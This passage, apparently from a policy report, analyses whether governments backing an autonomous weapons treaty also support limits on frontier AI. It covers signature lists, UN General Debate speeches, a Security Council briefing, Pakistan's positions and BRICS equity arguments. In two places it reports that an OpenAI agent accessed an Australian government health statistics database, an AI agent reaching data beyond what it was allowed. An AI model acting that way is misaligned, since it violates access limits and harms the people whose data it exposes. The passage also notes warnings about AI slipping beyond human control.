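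The numbers for champions and opponents are exact, given the definitions. Three of the ten champions signed at least one statement, about twice the rate for all states. Four of the twelve opponents did too, a slightly higher rate. But both groups are tiny. If 27 of 195 states signed at random, they would include three or more champions about one time in seven, and four or more opponents about one time in fifteen, so neither result is strong evidence of a difference from other states. Still, governments that reject a weapons treaty signed at least as often as those that champion one, which makes it hard to conclude that concern about autonomous weapons leads a government to sign a statement on frontier AI.

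Norway supports an autonomous weapons treaty and Britain opposes one, but both signed in Paris. Three days later their ministers signed the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two governments plan to work more closely on testing advanced models and on international AI governance, and to look for opportunities to develop and adopt "AI-enabled defence capabilities" together. The statement does not mention autonomous weapons, and nothing in it suggests that either government sees their disagreement over a treaty as an obstacle to this cooperation.

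Signing varies much more clearly by region than by treaty position. No Latin American or Caribbean government is on the Call's launch list, among the four names added later or on the Paris list. Yet the region is one of the strongest supporters of a weapons treaty. More than 30 states backed the Belén Communiqué, and 15 Caribbean states adopted their own declaration in September 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). If Automated Decision Research counts the Belén countries as supporters, roughly a quarter of all treaty supporters come from this region. It also includes four of the ten champions: Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama. Three of the six champions elsewhere signed.

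Europe, by contrast, accounts for 11 of the 20 launch states, not counting Türkiye or Kazakhstan, and all four later signatories. Sierra Leone, Kenya and South Africa are the only African signatories, although the whole African Group called for a weapons treaty in 2018. Treaty supporters in western Europe were far more likely to sign than those in Central America, so geography, or something correlated with it, probably matters more here than a state's position in the weapons debate.

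### What a missing signature means

Unlike a General Assembly resolution, neither statement went to every government at once. Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad in the days before the launch, according to Digi.no, and a list assembled that quickly probably reflects whom he and Stubb knew well enough to call. Costa Rica's absence at the launch could mean that it objected to the text, or simply that nobody in Oslo or Helsinki had a ready way to reach its president, and the list doesn't show which. Absences from the Paris Declaration are even harder to interpret, because the signatories had taken part in the day's discussions, and a government that was not at the meeting had no obvious chance to sign.

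The Call stayed open to other leaders after its launch, so a missing name becomes somewhat more informative as time passes. The early lists were misleading about a few governments if read as a record of opposition. On 22 September, Stanciuc noted that France, Japan and the United Kingdom were among the AI powers that had not signed. France reportedly joined within two days, and all three had signed in Paris by November. According to the lists considered here, the United States, China and India, which Stanciuc also named as absent, have signed neither text.

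Signatures also come from a different part of government than weapons policy does. Most of the Call's signatories are presidents and prime ministers, though the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. In Geneva, disarmament diplomats and defence officials represent a state, often with instructions that have hardly changed in years. A prime minister can sign a one-page statement on AI without anyone checking whether it fits the country's position on autonomous weapons. The comparison is therefore a weaker test of consistent conviction than it first appears, because in some governments the same officials may never have considered both decisions.

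EU members are also hard to count because Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Some governments may have felt that her signature made theirs unnecessary, but eight EU members still signed separately at the launch. If her signature counted for all 27 members, the Call would gain Belgium, a champion, and Poland, an opponent. The totals for the two statements together would rise to four of ten champions and five of twelve opponents, so the comparison between the two groups would change little.

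### The earlier lists from Bletchley and Seoul

Two older lists of signatories help with the question of invitations because they come from summits with different hosts. The United Kingdom hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration, and South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement in Seoul. In the text that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published, ministers recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models. Both statements concentrate on understanding and assessing risk, and neither contains a call for a cap or pause.

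| Statement | Champions that signed | Opponents that signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Brazil, Ireland, Philippines | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Mexico, New Zealand, Philippines | The same seven |

Seven of the twelve states that oppose an autonomous weapons treaty signed both statements. Both hosts opposed a treaty themselves, and they invited allies and countries with large AI industries. Opposition to a treaty is concentrated in these countries, so the overlap is not very surprising. But it means that concern about frontier AI at this level has never been exclusive to the humanitarian disarmament camp, the governments that seek to restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people.

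The older lists also make it less likely that some of the 2026 absences were refusals. Seven of the ten champions signed at least one of the four statements. Belgium, Costa Rica and Panama signed none, though the EU, of which Belgium is a member, signed both earlier ones. Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and the Philippines all signed a mild text on frontier AI when they were at the summit. They may have lost interest since, or found the 2026 texts too strong, but the simpler explanation is that someone else chose whom to invite in 2026.

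Costa Rica, the host of the Belén conference, stands out more, because it appears on none of the four lists.

### A red lines call without governments

None of these statements reaches the fourth step, but the earlier *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does. Launched during the General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, it urges governments to agree on prohibitions for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its organisers define red lines as uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples, none of which signatories are specifically asked to endorse, include killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The call therefore treats a ban on autonomous weapons and limits on advanced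 AI as parts of one project, a connection that a treaty champion might be expected to make.

More than 300 prominent individuals and over 90 organisations have signed the statement, but no government has. The signatories include 11 former heads of state and ministers, among them Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. Because they no longer hold office, their signatures do not commit their countries' governments to anything.

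The absence of governments is limited evidence of their views, because the form for new signatories offers only "individual" and "organisation" as options, and the campaign addresses governments rather than recruiting them as co-signers. Any state could still have adopted the demand in a speech or draft resolution, and a champion that did so would have reached the fourth step. By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement the organisers wanted, and the two statements that leaders signed that autumn contain no red lines.

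### The Manchester Compact

The list of states that sign Britain's proposed AI agreement may be more informative. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which said Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham said that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

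As outlined, the compact would be another second-step text, close in content to the Paris Declaration. It is meant for the G20, whose membership is fixed at 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so it is clear who is invited. Brazil and Mexico, two of the most active treaty champions, are members. Neither signed in 2026, and both will have to take a position. Seven of the 19 countries are treaty opponents, including the United States, Russia and Britain itself.

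Most champions will have no direct say in the G20. Austria, Belgium and Ireland will be represented only through the EU, and Sierra Leone only through the African Union. Costa Rica, New Zealand, Panama and the Philippines will have no representation unless Britain invites them as guests. The G20 prefers to adopt its texts by consensus, which could hide differences between members, as it did for the General Assembly's first AI resolution. Members' positions would then be clearer in the drafts than in the final text, especially if Brazil or Mexico asks for something stronger than disclosure and the United States has it removed.

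## What treaty supporters said about frontier AI at the UN in 2026

Speeches in the General Debate, the week in September when leaders address the UN General Assembly, avoid one weakness of the signature lists because no organiser decides who takes part. Any member can speak, and can say as much or as little about AI as it likes. Governments also discussed AI at two narrower UN meetings in 2026, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and a Security Council briefing on frontier AI risk on 23 September.

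The setting affects what a government is likely to raise. The General Assembly limited the Global Dialogue to non-military AI, so a treaty supporter that didn't mention autonomous weapons there was keeping to the Dialogue's scope. The Security Council deals with international peace and security, so even a speaker worried mainly about language models had a reason to talk about war there. Of the three occasions, the General Debate was where a government could most easily have argued for both an autonomous weapons treaty and limits on frontier AI in the same speech.

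### The General Debate

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the 2026 General Debate, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. *Strategic Blindness at UNGA 81* (2026), an opinion article by Shihana Mohamed in Global Issues, reports that 86 of the 174 speakers up to 26 September had raised technology and AI. Even if all twenty remaining speakers did so too, the total would be 106. The count of 128 probably includes passing mentions.

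Many of the 128 must have been treaty supporters. Automated Decision Research counted 129 supporters among 195 states in 2025, so even if all 66 other states mentioned AI, about 60 supporters must have mentioned it too. But a mention alone doesn't put a government on the four-step scale, because a president might mention AI only to promise an AI tutor for every school.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, raised both causes in his speech opening the debate. He said that humanity must shape AI and, a moment later, that "killer robots must have no place in our future". China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also urged governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight. This is roughly what one would expect from a treaty supporter who also backed controls on frontier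 AI, but even Guterres did not ask for a cap or pause, and his speech does not commit any government to act.

The leaders who spoke on the first day had other priorities. President Lula of Brazil, which champions an autonomous weapons treaty, said that failing to take up the regulation of big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission". President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, which opposes such a treaty, warned that AI could deepen inequality and promised to set up a global AI hub to help with problems such as climate change and food security. Concern about unequal access evidently extends beyond poor countries and treaty supporters.

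Several speakers also complained about the concentration of power in a few companies, but they did not all want the same remedy. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said countries should be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He also wanted every region to develop its own computing power and large language models, and said France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models. A government can object to the power of today's frontier developers and still want more such developers, so I would not count these complaints as support for a limit on frontier AI.

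### The Security Council's briefing on frontier AI

The Security Council had discussed AI before, including in a September 2025 debate. The Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

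Four outside speakers briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. A licence that a regulator could refuse would be a frontier AI limit, on the third step of the scale.

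Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If governments made this principle compulsory, it would prohibit some models and reach the fourth step. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would restrict a use of AI, and a developer could comply without training a smaller model.

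The United States and China gave the other members little reason to expect agreement. The US president had told the Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States then warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China wanted equal attention to development and security, and called for shared global governance.

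The other three permanent members differed from each other too, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Barrot, for France, said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, which is a third-step request. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and said that the benefits depended on regulation. Russia agreed that humans must control AI's functions, but argued that each state should set those controls itself.

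### Treaty supporters on the Council

None of the five permanent members is clearly a treaty supporter, so the treaty's supporters were among the ten elected members.

| Position on a weapons treaty | Elected Council members, September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Champion | Panama |
| Supporter | Colombia, Pakistan |
| Supporter through a regional position | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Somalia |
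| Supporter or undeclared | Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia |

Colombia backed the Belén Communiqué along with other Latin American and Caribbean states. Liberia belongs to the West African group that met in Freetown, and the African Group's 2018 call for a treaty covers the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia. These regional positions are weaker evidence than a national statement.

Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had signed the Call for Control two days before the briefing. None of the six members in the first three rows had signed it. All six are in Latin America, Africa or South Asia, so this fits the regional pattern of signatures.

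Three weeks earlier, Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, had proposed reforms to the multilateral system and international governance of AI based on security, human rights and human oversight, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Canciller de Panamá pide una nueva arquitectura de gobernanza mundial* (2026). International governance could mean binding rules or an institution, so Panama's request is on the third step at most. "Human oversight" could apply to a weapon, a frontier model or a computer program that decides who receives welfare payments.

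Of the governments that spoke at the briefing, Xinhua covered only the five permanent members, so its report provides no evidence either way about Colombia, Liberia or Panama. Pakistani media covered Pakistan's speech much more fully.

### Pakistan's record on weapons and AI

If support for an autonomous weapons treaty carries over to limits on frontier AI, Pakistan should be among the states that back both. In 2013, before the Geneva talks began, it became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It also had repeated opportunities to speak about AI as a member of the Security Council in 2025–2026 (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Deputy Prime Minister and Foreign Minister addresses the United Nations Security Council*).

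At the Council's September 2025 debate, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said, "Applications, without meaningful human control, should be prohibited." The state news agency APP reported the remark in *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter's oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. Asif almost certainly meant military applications rather than all uses of AI, because "meaningful human control" is a standard phrase in the weapons debate and he had been stressing that international law must govern military uses of AI in particular.

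The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* reports that Asif also cited the recent fighting between India and Pakistan. He said nuclear-armed states had reportedly used autonomous munitions against each other for the first time in that conflict. Pakistan is therefore partly worried about the autonomous weapons that India, a larger neighbour that opposes the treaty, might use against it.

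An undated disarmament speech from Pakistan's Mission to the UN in Geneva, *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, also treats AI mainly as a military technology. The delegation describes AI's "march from algorithms to armaments" and complains that no adequate guardrails govern its design, development and deployment. It then asks whether humans will continue to hold the "off switch". The delegation was talking about AI on the battlefield, although the question sounds like a worry about loss of control.

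In September 2026, Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, discussed civilian AI in more depth at the Council's briefing. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he called for guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks to keep AI from adding to the arms race, and for restraint and confidence-building in military uses. He also warned that efforts to "pace the AI frontier" must not become a new form of gatekeeping. He argued that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back.

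He was responding to a real proposal. Altman and Amodei had both called for slower AI development before they came to the Council, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). A country without a frontier developer could reasonably be suspicious when the leading companies suggest that everyone slow down, because a limit could, depending on its design, keep those companies ahead permanently.

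Dar did not reject pacing altogether, though. He said that decisions about the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", and that states should deal with AI in UN forums open to all. This could mean that Pakistan would support a limit if it had a say in it. But such a forum is likely to be slow, as Pakistan knows from the weapons talks, so a government that insists on one may in effect be postponing any limit for years.

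Pakistan's other choices suggest that it puts access to AI first. In July 2026 it became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative, as Dawn's *Pakistan becomes founding member of World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation* (2026) reports. At the Council, Dar praised the organisation as a step towards developing AI "for good, and for all", and ended by promising to work on the global AI divide.

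Two months later, at a debate on emerging technologies in late November, Pakistan did ask the Council for a prohibition. *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (Geo News, 2026) reports that its ambassador said AI must never be used to target nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so the ban would protect its own command system. The request falls outside the scale because it restricts a military use of AI, but it shows that Pakistan is willing to demand outright bans. In the reported speeches, it has not demanded one on training or releasing frontier models.

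At the same November meeting, Guterres repeated his call for urgent negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Geo News reports no similar call from Pakistan, which had been advocating such negotiations for thirteen years.

I think fear of falling behind explains Pakistan's record better than a general concern about human control does. On that view, Pakistan favours a weapons ban because it would restrain rivals with better technology, and distrusts limits on frontier AI because they might stop it from catching up.

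### An ambiguous passage in Dar's speech

One passage in Dar's speech could support a different conclusion. Geo News paraphrased him as saying that the top priority was to keep human judgement and control at every stage of AI design, development and integration. He added that people must stay in charge of how AI systems are structured and of "limiting the speed and nature of their future capabilities".

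Dar may have been talking about weapons. He had just described AI as a force multiplier that was opening a new chapter in modern warfare, and armed forces often speak of integrating AI into their operations. Human judgement and control are also familiar terms from the Geneva talks. If he meant weapons, the passage falls outside the scale.

But the last few words fit the weapons debate badly, because treaty supporters want limits on how armed forces use weapons and rarely discuss how fast a technology improves. The meeting did, however, take place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Dar may have meant that people, not AI systems, should decide how capable the next generation becomes. Taken literally, a limit on the speed and nature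 of future capabilities is a cap, which would put Pakistan on the fourth step.

I don't think the passage is enough for that, because it doesn't specify which "humans" it means. If OpenAI's staff choose how quickly to train their next model, humans are setting the speed, and OpenAI has already met the requirement. To reach the fourth step, Dar would have needed to ask governments to impose the limit. His later warning about gatekeeping shows that he was thinking about frontier models by then, but it makes him sound more worried about who sets the pace than about how fast it is.

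His call for regulations and governance frameworks is easier to classify, and it puts Pakistan on the third step. It doesn't count as a call for frontier AI limits, because nothing in the report indicates the rules would restrict what developers may build, train or release.

The wording is also a journalist's paraphrase, and other outlets reported different parts of the speech. Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan's commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026), a short summary by the state broadcaster, covers equitable access and the arms race but omits the remark about speed. The Express Tribune headlined its report *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). Readers of different reports could therefore form quite different ideas of Pakistan's priorities.

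### How the supporters compare with other governments

The next table uses the remarks above to compare three treaty supporters with four other governments. The remarks are a convenience sample, taken from reports that quote only parts of much longer speeches, so an empty cell doesn't mean that a government ignored the subject. I left out a column for autonomous weapons because none of the remarks mentions them by name.

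| Government | Position on a weapons treaty | Loss of control | Unequal access or concentrated power | Place on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Champion | | Yes | Third step, with the content of the rules unspecified |
| Panama | Champion | Possibly, as "human oversight" | | Third step at most |
| Pakistan | Supporter | Probably | Yes | Third step, but no clear frontier AI limit |
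| France | Undeclared | Yes | Yes | Third step |
| United Kingdom | Opponent | | | Second step, perhaps third |
| Russia | Opponent | Possibly, as human control of AI's functions | | First step at most |
| South Korea | Opponent | | Yes | Off the scale |

The three treaty supporters asked for somewhat more than the three opponents did, as one would expect if support for a treaty carried over to frontier AI. With only seven governments, this is very weak evidence. France, which has not declared a position on a weapons treaty, asked for as much as any of the supporters. Barrot's remark about keeping capabilities in step with human understanding is closer to a limit on frontier AI than anything Brazil or Panama reportedly said.

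The row for Russia shows that "human control" is a poor guide to what a government wants. Russia opposes a weapons treaty, yet it told the Council that reducing the risks of AI starts with human control. A government can use the phrase to sound concerned about weapons, models or both, while each state remains free to decide what control means.

Omissions are hard to interpret as well. The UN asks leaders to keep their General Debate speeches to fifteen minutes, and most want to cover wars, debt and climate change. A treaty champion that left out frontier AI may simply have had more urgent things to discuss. Mentioning it also committed a state to almost nothing, since no vote or treaty follows from a speech. The rise from five mentions to 128 in four years probably reflects AI's growing prominence more than any change in what governments are prepared to do about it.

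For some supporters, the texts they have signed are better evidence of their position than a speech. Ireland and the Philippines both champion the treaty. Ireland has signed the Call for Control, which goes further than the Bletchley and Seoul statements, the only ones the Philippines has signed. Neither country has asked for a limit on frontier AI in those texts.

The Holy See comes closest to favouring restrictions in both areas. It supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in June 2024 Pope Francis urged leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, to work towards banning such weapons. In his message for the World Day of Peace that January, he asked governments to adopt a binding international treaty regulating the development and use of AI. That is a clear third-step request, and a treaty covering development could restrict what companies build. But Francis did not specify what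 it should forbid, and he was speaking of AI in its many forms, so he may not have had frontier models particularly in mind. The Holy See is also a UN observer, with no vote in the General Assembly.

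## Development and equity in bloc declarations

Many treaty supporters have said little about civilian AI individually and speak mainly through blocs. The largest is the Group of 77, in which 134 developing countries negotiate together at the UN, usually alongside China. Half of the ten treaty champions are members: Brazil, Costa Rica, Panama, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. India and North Korea, which oppose a treaty, also belong to it. The African Union has 55 members, and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, has eleven.

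### What the joint texts ask for

| Text | Main requests | Severe risks | Restrictions on models or trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group of 77, Havana Declaration, September 2023 | Technology transfer, finance, skills | Not a theme | Against technology monopolies and sanctions on developing countries |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Training, infrastructure, shared knowledge | Safety in general terms | For a non-discriminatory business environment |
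| African Union AI strategy, July 2024 | Computing power, local data, skills, investment | Mainly social harms | No call for limits on frontier models |
| BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 | Technology, components, finance, data, open models, a UN lead | Very advanced AI, mainly as a source of inequality | Against barriers to AI development and supply chains |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Affordable access, skills, research infrastructure | None named | Voluntary measures only |

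Group of 77 leaders met in Havana to discuss science and technology in general. They rejected technological monopolies that hold developing countries back and wanted an end to sanctions that cut countries off from technology. The meeting took place about six weeks before the Bletchley summit, when few governments had a position on frontier AI, so one would not expect the leaders to say much about severe risks.

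Resolution 78/311 came ten months later. China sponsored it and the United States supported it, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*. The Assembly asked richer countries to help poorer ones build skills and infrastructure. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which China probably meant as a criticism of American controls on chip exports. The United States did not block the phrase, so it can't have seen it as much of a constraint.

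African governments adopted the African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in the same month. They wanted computing power, African datasets, skills, investment, and rules that each country would write for itself. The risks they discussed were mostly bias, disinformation, lost jobs and damage to African cultures. For most of these governments, such harms are much more immediate than loss of control over AI.

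The BRICS leaders went into more detail in their statement on AI governance, issued in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. The statement covers only non-military AI. It declares that every country has the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI" and asks for cooperation on access to the technology and to "critical components", which probably means advanced chips. The leaders also encouraged open-source development, in which a developer publishes a model for others to run and modify, and wanted developing countries to have a real say in UN decisions on AI.

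The statement does include some safety requests. The leaders wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and they asked for transparency about the inputs and outputs of AI models and for independent audits to check for bias. These requests put the statement on the second step of the scale at most, and they apply to AI in general. The leaders came closest to addressing frontier AI in a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They urged a "prudent approach" to AGI, but the danger they described was that a few actors would control it and make other countries dependent on them.

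A government worried that only a few companies will have AGI would naturally want to help more countries build it, while one that fears nobody will be able to control AGI would want fewer developers to try.

The leaders also opposed "barriers to global AI development and supply chains" and did not want technical standards to keep developing countries out of the market. The reference to supply chains fits export controls on chips better than safety rules. But taken literally, "barriers to global AI development" would include a cap on training, and the leaders made no exception for safety.

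Later BRICS texts kept this emphasis. Foreign ministers asked for equitable access to resources in September 2025, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). In May 2026 they again wanted to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The leaders met in New Delhi that September, two months after the Hugging Face incident. People's Daily Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) includes only one remark on AI, that it offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, though a news summary may have left out a warning. The leaders also complained about trade restrictions that break World Trade Organization rules, according to China.com.cn's Chinese text, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026). That complaint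 was about trade in general and mentioned tariffs and environmental protectionism.

The New Delhi AI summit of February 2026 was a separate event with many more participants, in the same series as Bletchley and Seoul. Participants at Bletchley had warned of catastrophic harm, but those in New Delhi said only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in their fairly short declaration. Most of the text concerns affordable access, skills, research and energy efficiency, so it falls outside the scale.

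The declaration's published list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, so two names may have been added later.) Seven of the ten champions are on the list, all but Costa Rica, Panama and Sierra Leone. So are ten of the twelve treaty opponents, including the United States and Russia, which suggests that the declaration requires little. Champions and opponents both endorsed it at higher rates than states overall (45 per cent).

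### Brazil and its two sets of partners

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025 and hosted the Rio summit. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that President Lula told the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". He was evidently referring to the owners of AI companies. The summit's statement is mainly about access, although a government worried about those owners might well want strict rules for their companies.

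Two months later, Brazil led the 42 states that declared the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons ready for negotiation. No other BRICS member joined, according to the list in Moyes. Brazil's partners on weapons were mostly European and Latin American, while its partners on civilian AI included Russia and India, which oppose a weapons treaty. This disagreement may be why the BRICS leaders restricted their statement to non-military AI.

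The 41 states that partnered with Brazil on autonomous weapons later split over frontier AI. Eight signed the Call for Control at its launch, and three more reportedly joined within days. All eleven except Kazakhstan are European, consistent with the regional pattern of signatures.

Brazil's domestic AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, goes further than the BRICS statement. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the Senate's version, developers of general-purpose AI that poses a systemic risk would have to assess their systems, document their tests and reduce the risks they find. These binding rules belong on the third step of the scale. They would restrict development only if a regulator could stop a developer that failed to reduce a risk. The senators were concerned mainly with fundamental rights rather than loss of control.

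The senators also put autonomous weapons on a list of banned AI systems. A treaty champion addressing both subjects in one law could be a sign that support for the treaty carries over to limits on frontier AI. But the bill exempts systems used only for national defence, so it is unclear how much the weapons ban would change. The senators treated general-purpose models much more leniently, regulating them without banning any class.

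Brazil's position was still mixed in the autumn of 2026. In September, Lula urged the General Assembly to take up AI regulation, and in November Brazil backed the Russian draft. Brazil appears to want both binding rules for AI companies and a larger share of the technology. It has not asked for a cap on frontier models in any of these texts, and the Senate bill suggests it would rather supervise developers than stop them.

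### The argument that equity comes first

Governments seldom set out the whole case for putting access ahead of limits, but the same three premises come up repeatedly:

1. The gains from AI go mainly to a few countries and companies.
2. Limits on frontier AI could lock in the lead that those countries and companies already have.
3. Rules that a few governments write for everyone else lack legitimacy.

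If all this is true, it seems to follow that the world should share AI more fairly before it restricts it.

There is strong evidence that AI is concentrated. National science academies from the BRICS countries complained in the Indian National Science Academy's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite figures from the UN's telecommunications agency showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such centre.

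These figures show who can build and run AI, which is not quite the same as who gains from it. A nurse in Malawi can use a model that runs in Virginia if the clinic has electricity and an internet connection, and if the model handles the local language. Those conditions often aren't met, so the gains are probably very uneven. But more powerful frontier models would not fix any of these problems by themselves, and limiting those models would not make the problems worse.

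Whether a limit on frontier AI would keep today's leaders ahead depends on its design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for this worry, because it recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could have a similar effect if it let OpenAI keep a model that nobody else could train. Expensive licences would also favour rich companies. A simple cap on training would do nearly the opposite, since it would stop the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping is therefore a good objection to some limits on frontier AI, but not to limits in general.

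The point about legitimacy is harder to answer. Camelli and de Mooij argue that if governments leave AI to "club arrangements" or the market, the rules will reflect the power of a small group. They report that 118 countries are outside existing international initiatives on AI governance. Only nine states signed the Paris Declaration, and few of the governments it would affect helped write it.

This is a good reason to bring more states into the negotiations. It's a weaker reason to have no limits, because without them a few companies make the decisions, and they have no mandate from Brazil or Malawi either. Wider participation can also weaken a declaration's content. The New Delhi declaration has more than three times as many state endorsers as the Call for Control had early signatories, but it contains almost nothing about risk.

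### The reply from cross-border harm

Even if all three premises hold, poorer states may have more to fear from unrestricted development than from limits. Camelli and de Mooij write that AI concentrates capabilities in a few states and firms but spreads the consequences across borders, and that many states have no infrastructure for safety testing. If criminals use a frontier model to attack hospital computers, a government without a frontier developer can't inspect the model, delay its release or switch it off. Australia, a rich country with capable security agencies, was in roughly this position when an OpenAI agent accessed its government's database of health statistics. A poorer government might not have learned of the intrusion.

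On this view, a state that can't protect itself from frontier AI has a stronger interest in limits than the United States does, since the United States can at least contact the developer directly. Such a state also gets less in return for the risk, because most of the profits go elsewhere.

Those who put equity first can reply that a shortage of doctors is a certain and present harm, while a catastrophe caused by AI may never happen. They can add that requests for training or computing power sometimes succeed, whereas a request that Washington and Beijing restrain their own companies would probably fail. These points help explain why a government might use its limited influence to seek access rather than limits, but they don't show that limits would leave poorer countries worse off.

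In climate negotiations, the Group of 77 has long asked rich countries to cut their emissions first and to pay for others to adapt, so equity is a reason for stricter limits on rich countries. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on American and Chinese developers, combined with shared computing power for everyone else. None of the five joint texts contains such a proposal. A likely explanation is that developing countries gain little from other countries' emissions but hope to use their AI models.

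### Testing whether the aims conflict

In the Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders promised that tighter controls would not mean "widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The Paris signatories, in the text from the Prime Minister of Canada, likewise opened by calling for AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all". Whether governments can keep such promises depends on the kind of oversight they intend.

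Testing and disclosure need not widen the gap, since a safety test in California takes nothing away from a school in Nairobi. The Call's signatories also want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Camelli and de Mooij, whose paper Norway helped to fund, propose a single UN agreement with one annex on evaluating frontier models and another on access to computing power, data and skills. Governments could then bargain over both at once. Still, neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration provides money or chips or sets a deadline for sharing anything, so a government in the Group of 77 might reasonably doubt their promises.

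Actual limits are more likely to cause a conflict, and three of the BRICS requests show where.

- **Open models.** Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can reliably withdraw it, so a limit on releasing dangerous models would rule out some open-source releases. But the BRICS leaders specifically encouraged open models that are "resource-efficient" and "specialized", most of which a limit on frontier models would leave alone.
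- **The right to develop AI.** The Call's promise covers access to AI's benefits, while the BRICS leaders also claimed a right to develop it. A cap would directly frustrate a country that wants its own frontier model. A country that only wants cheap and reliable AI services would lose much less.
- **Chips.** To check that everyone respects a cap, inspectors might need to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips. Governments that already resent export controls could see this as another barrier to trade.

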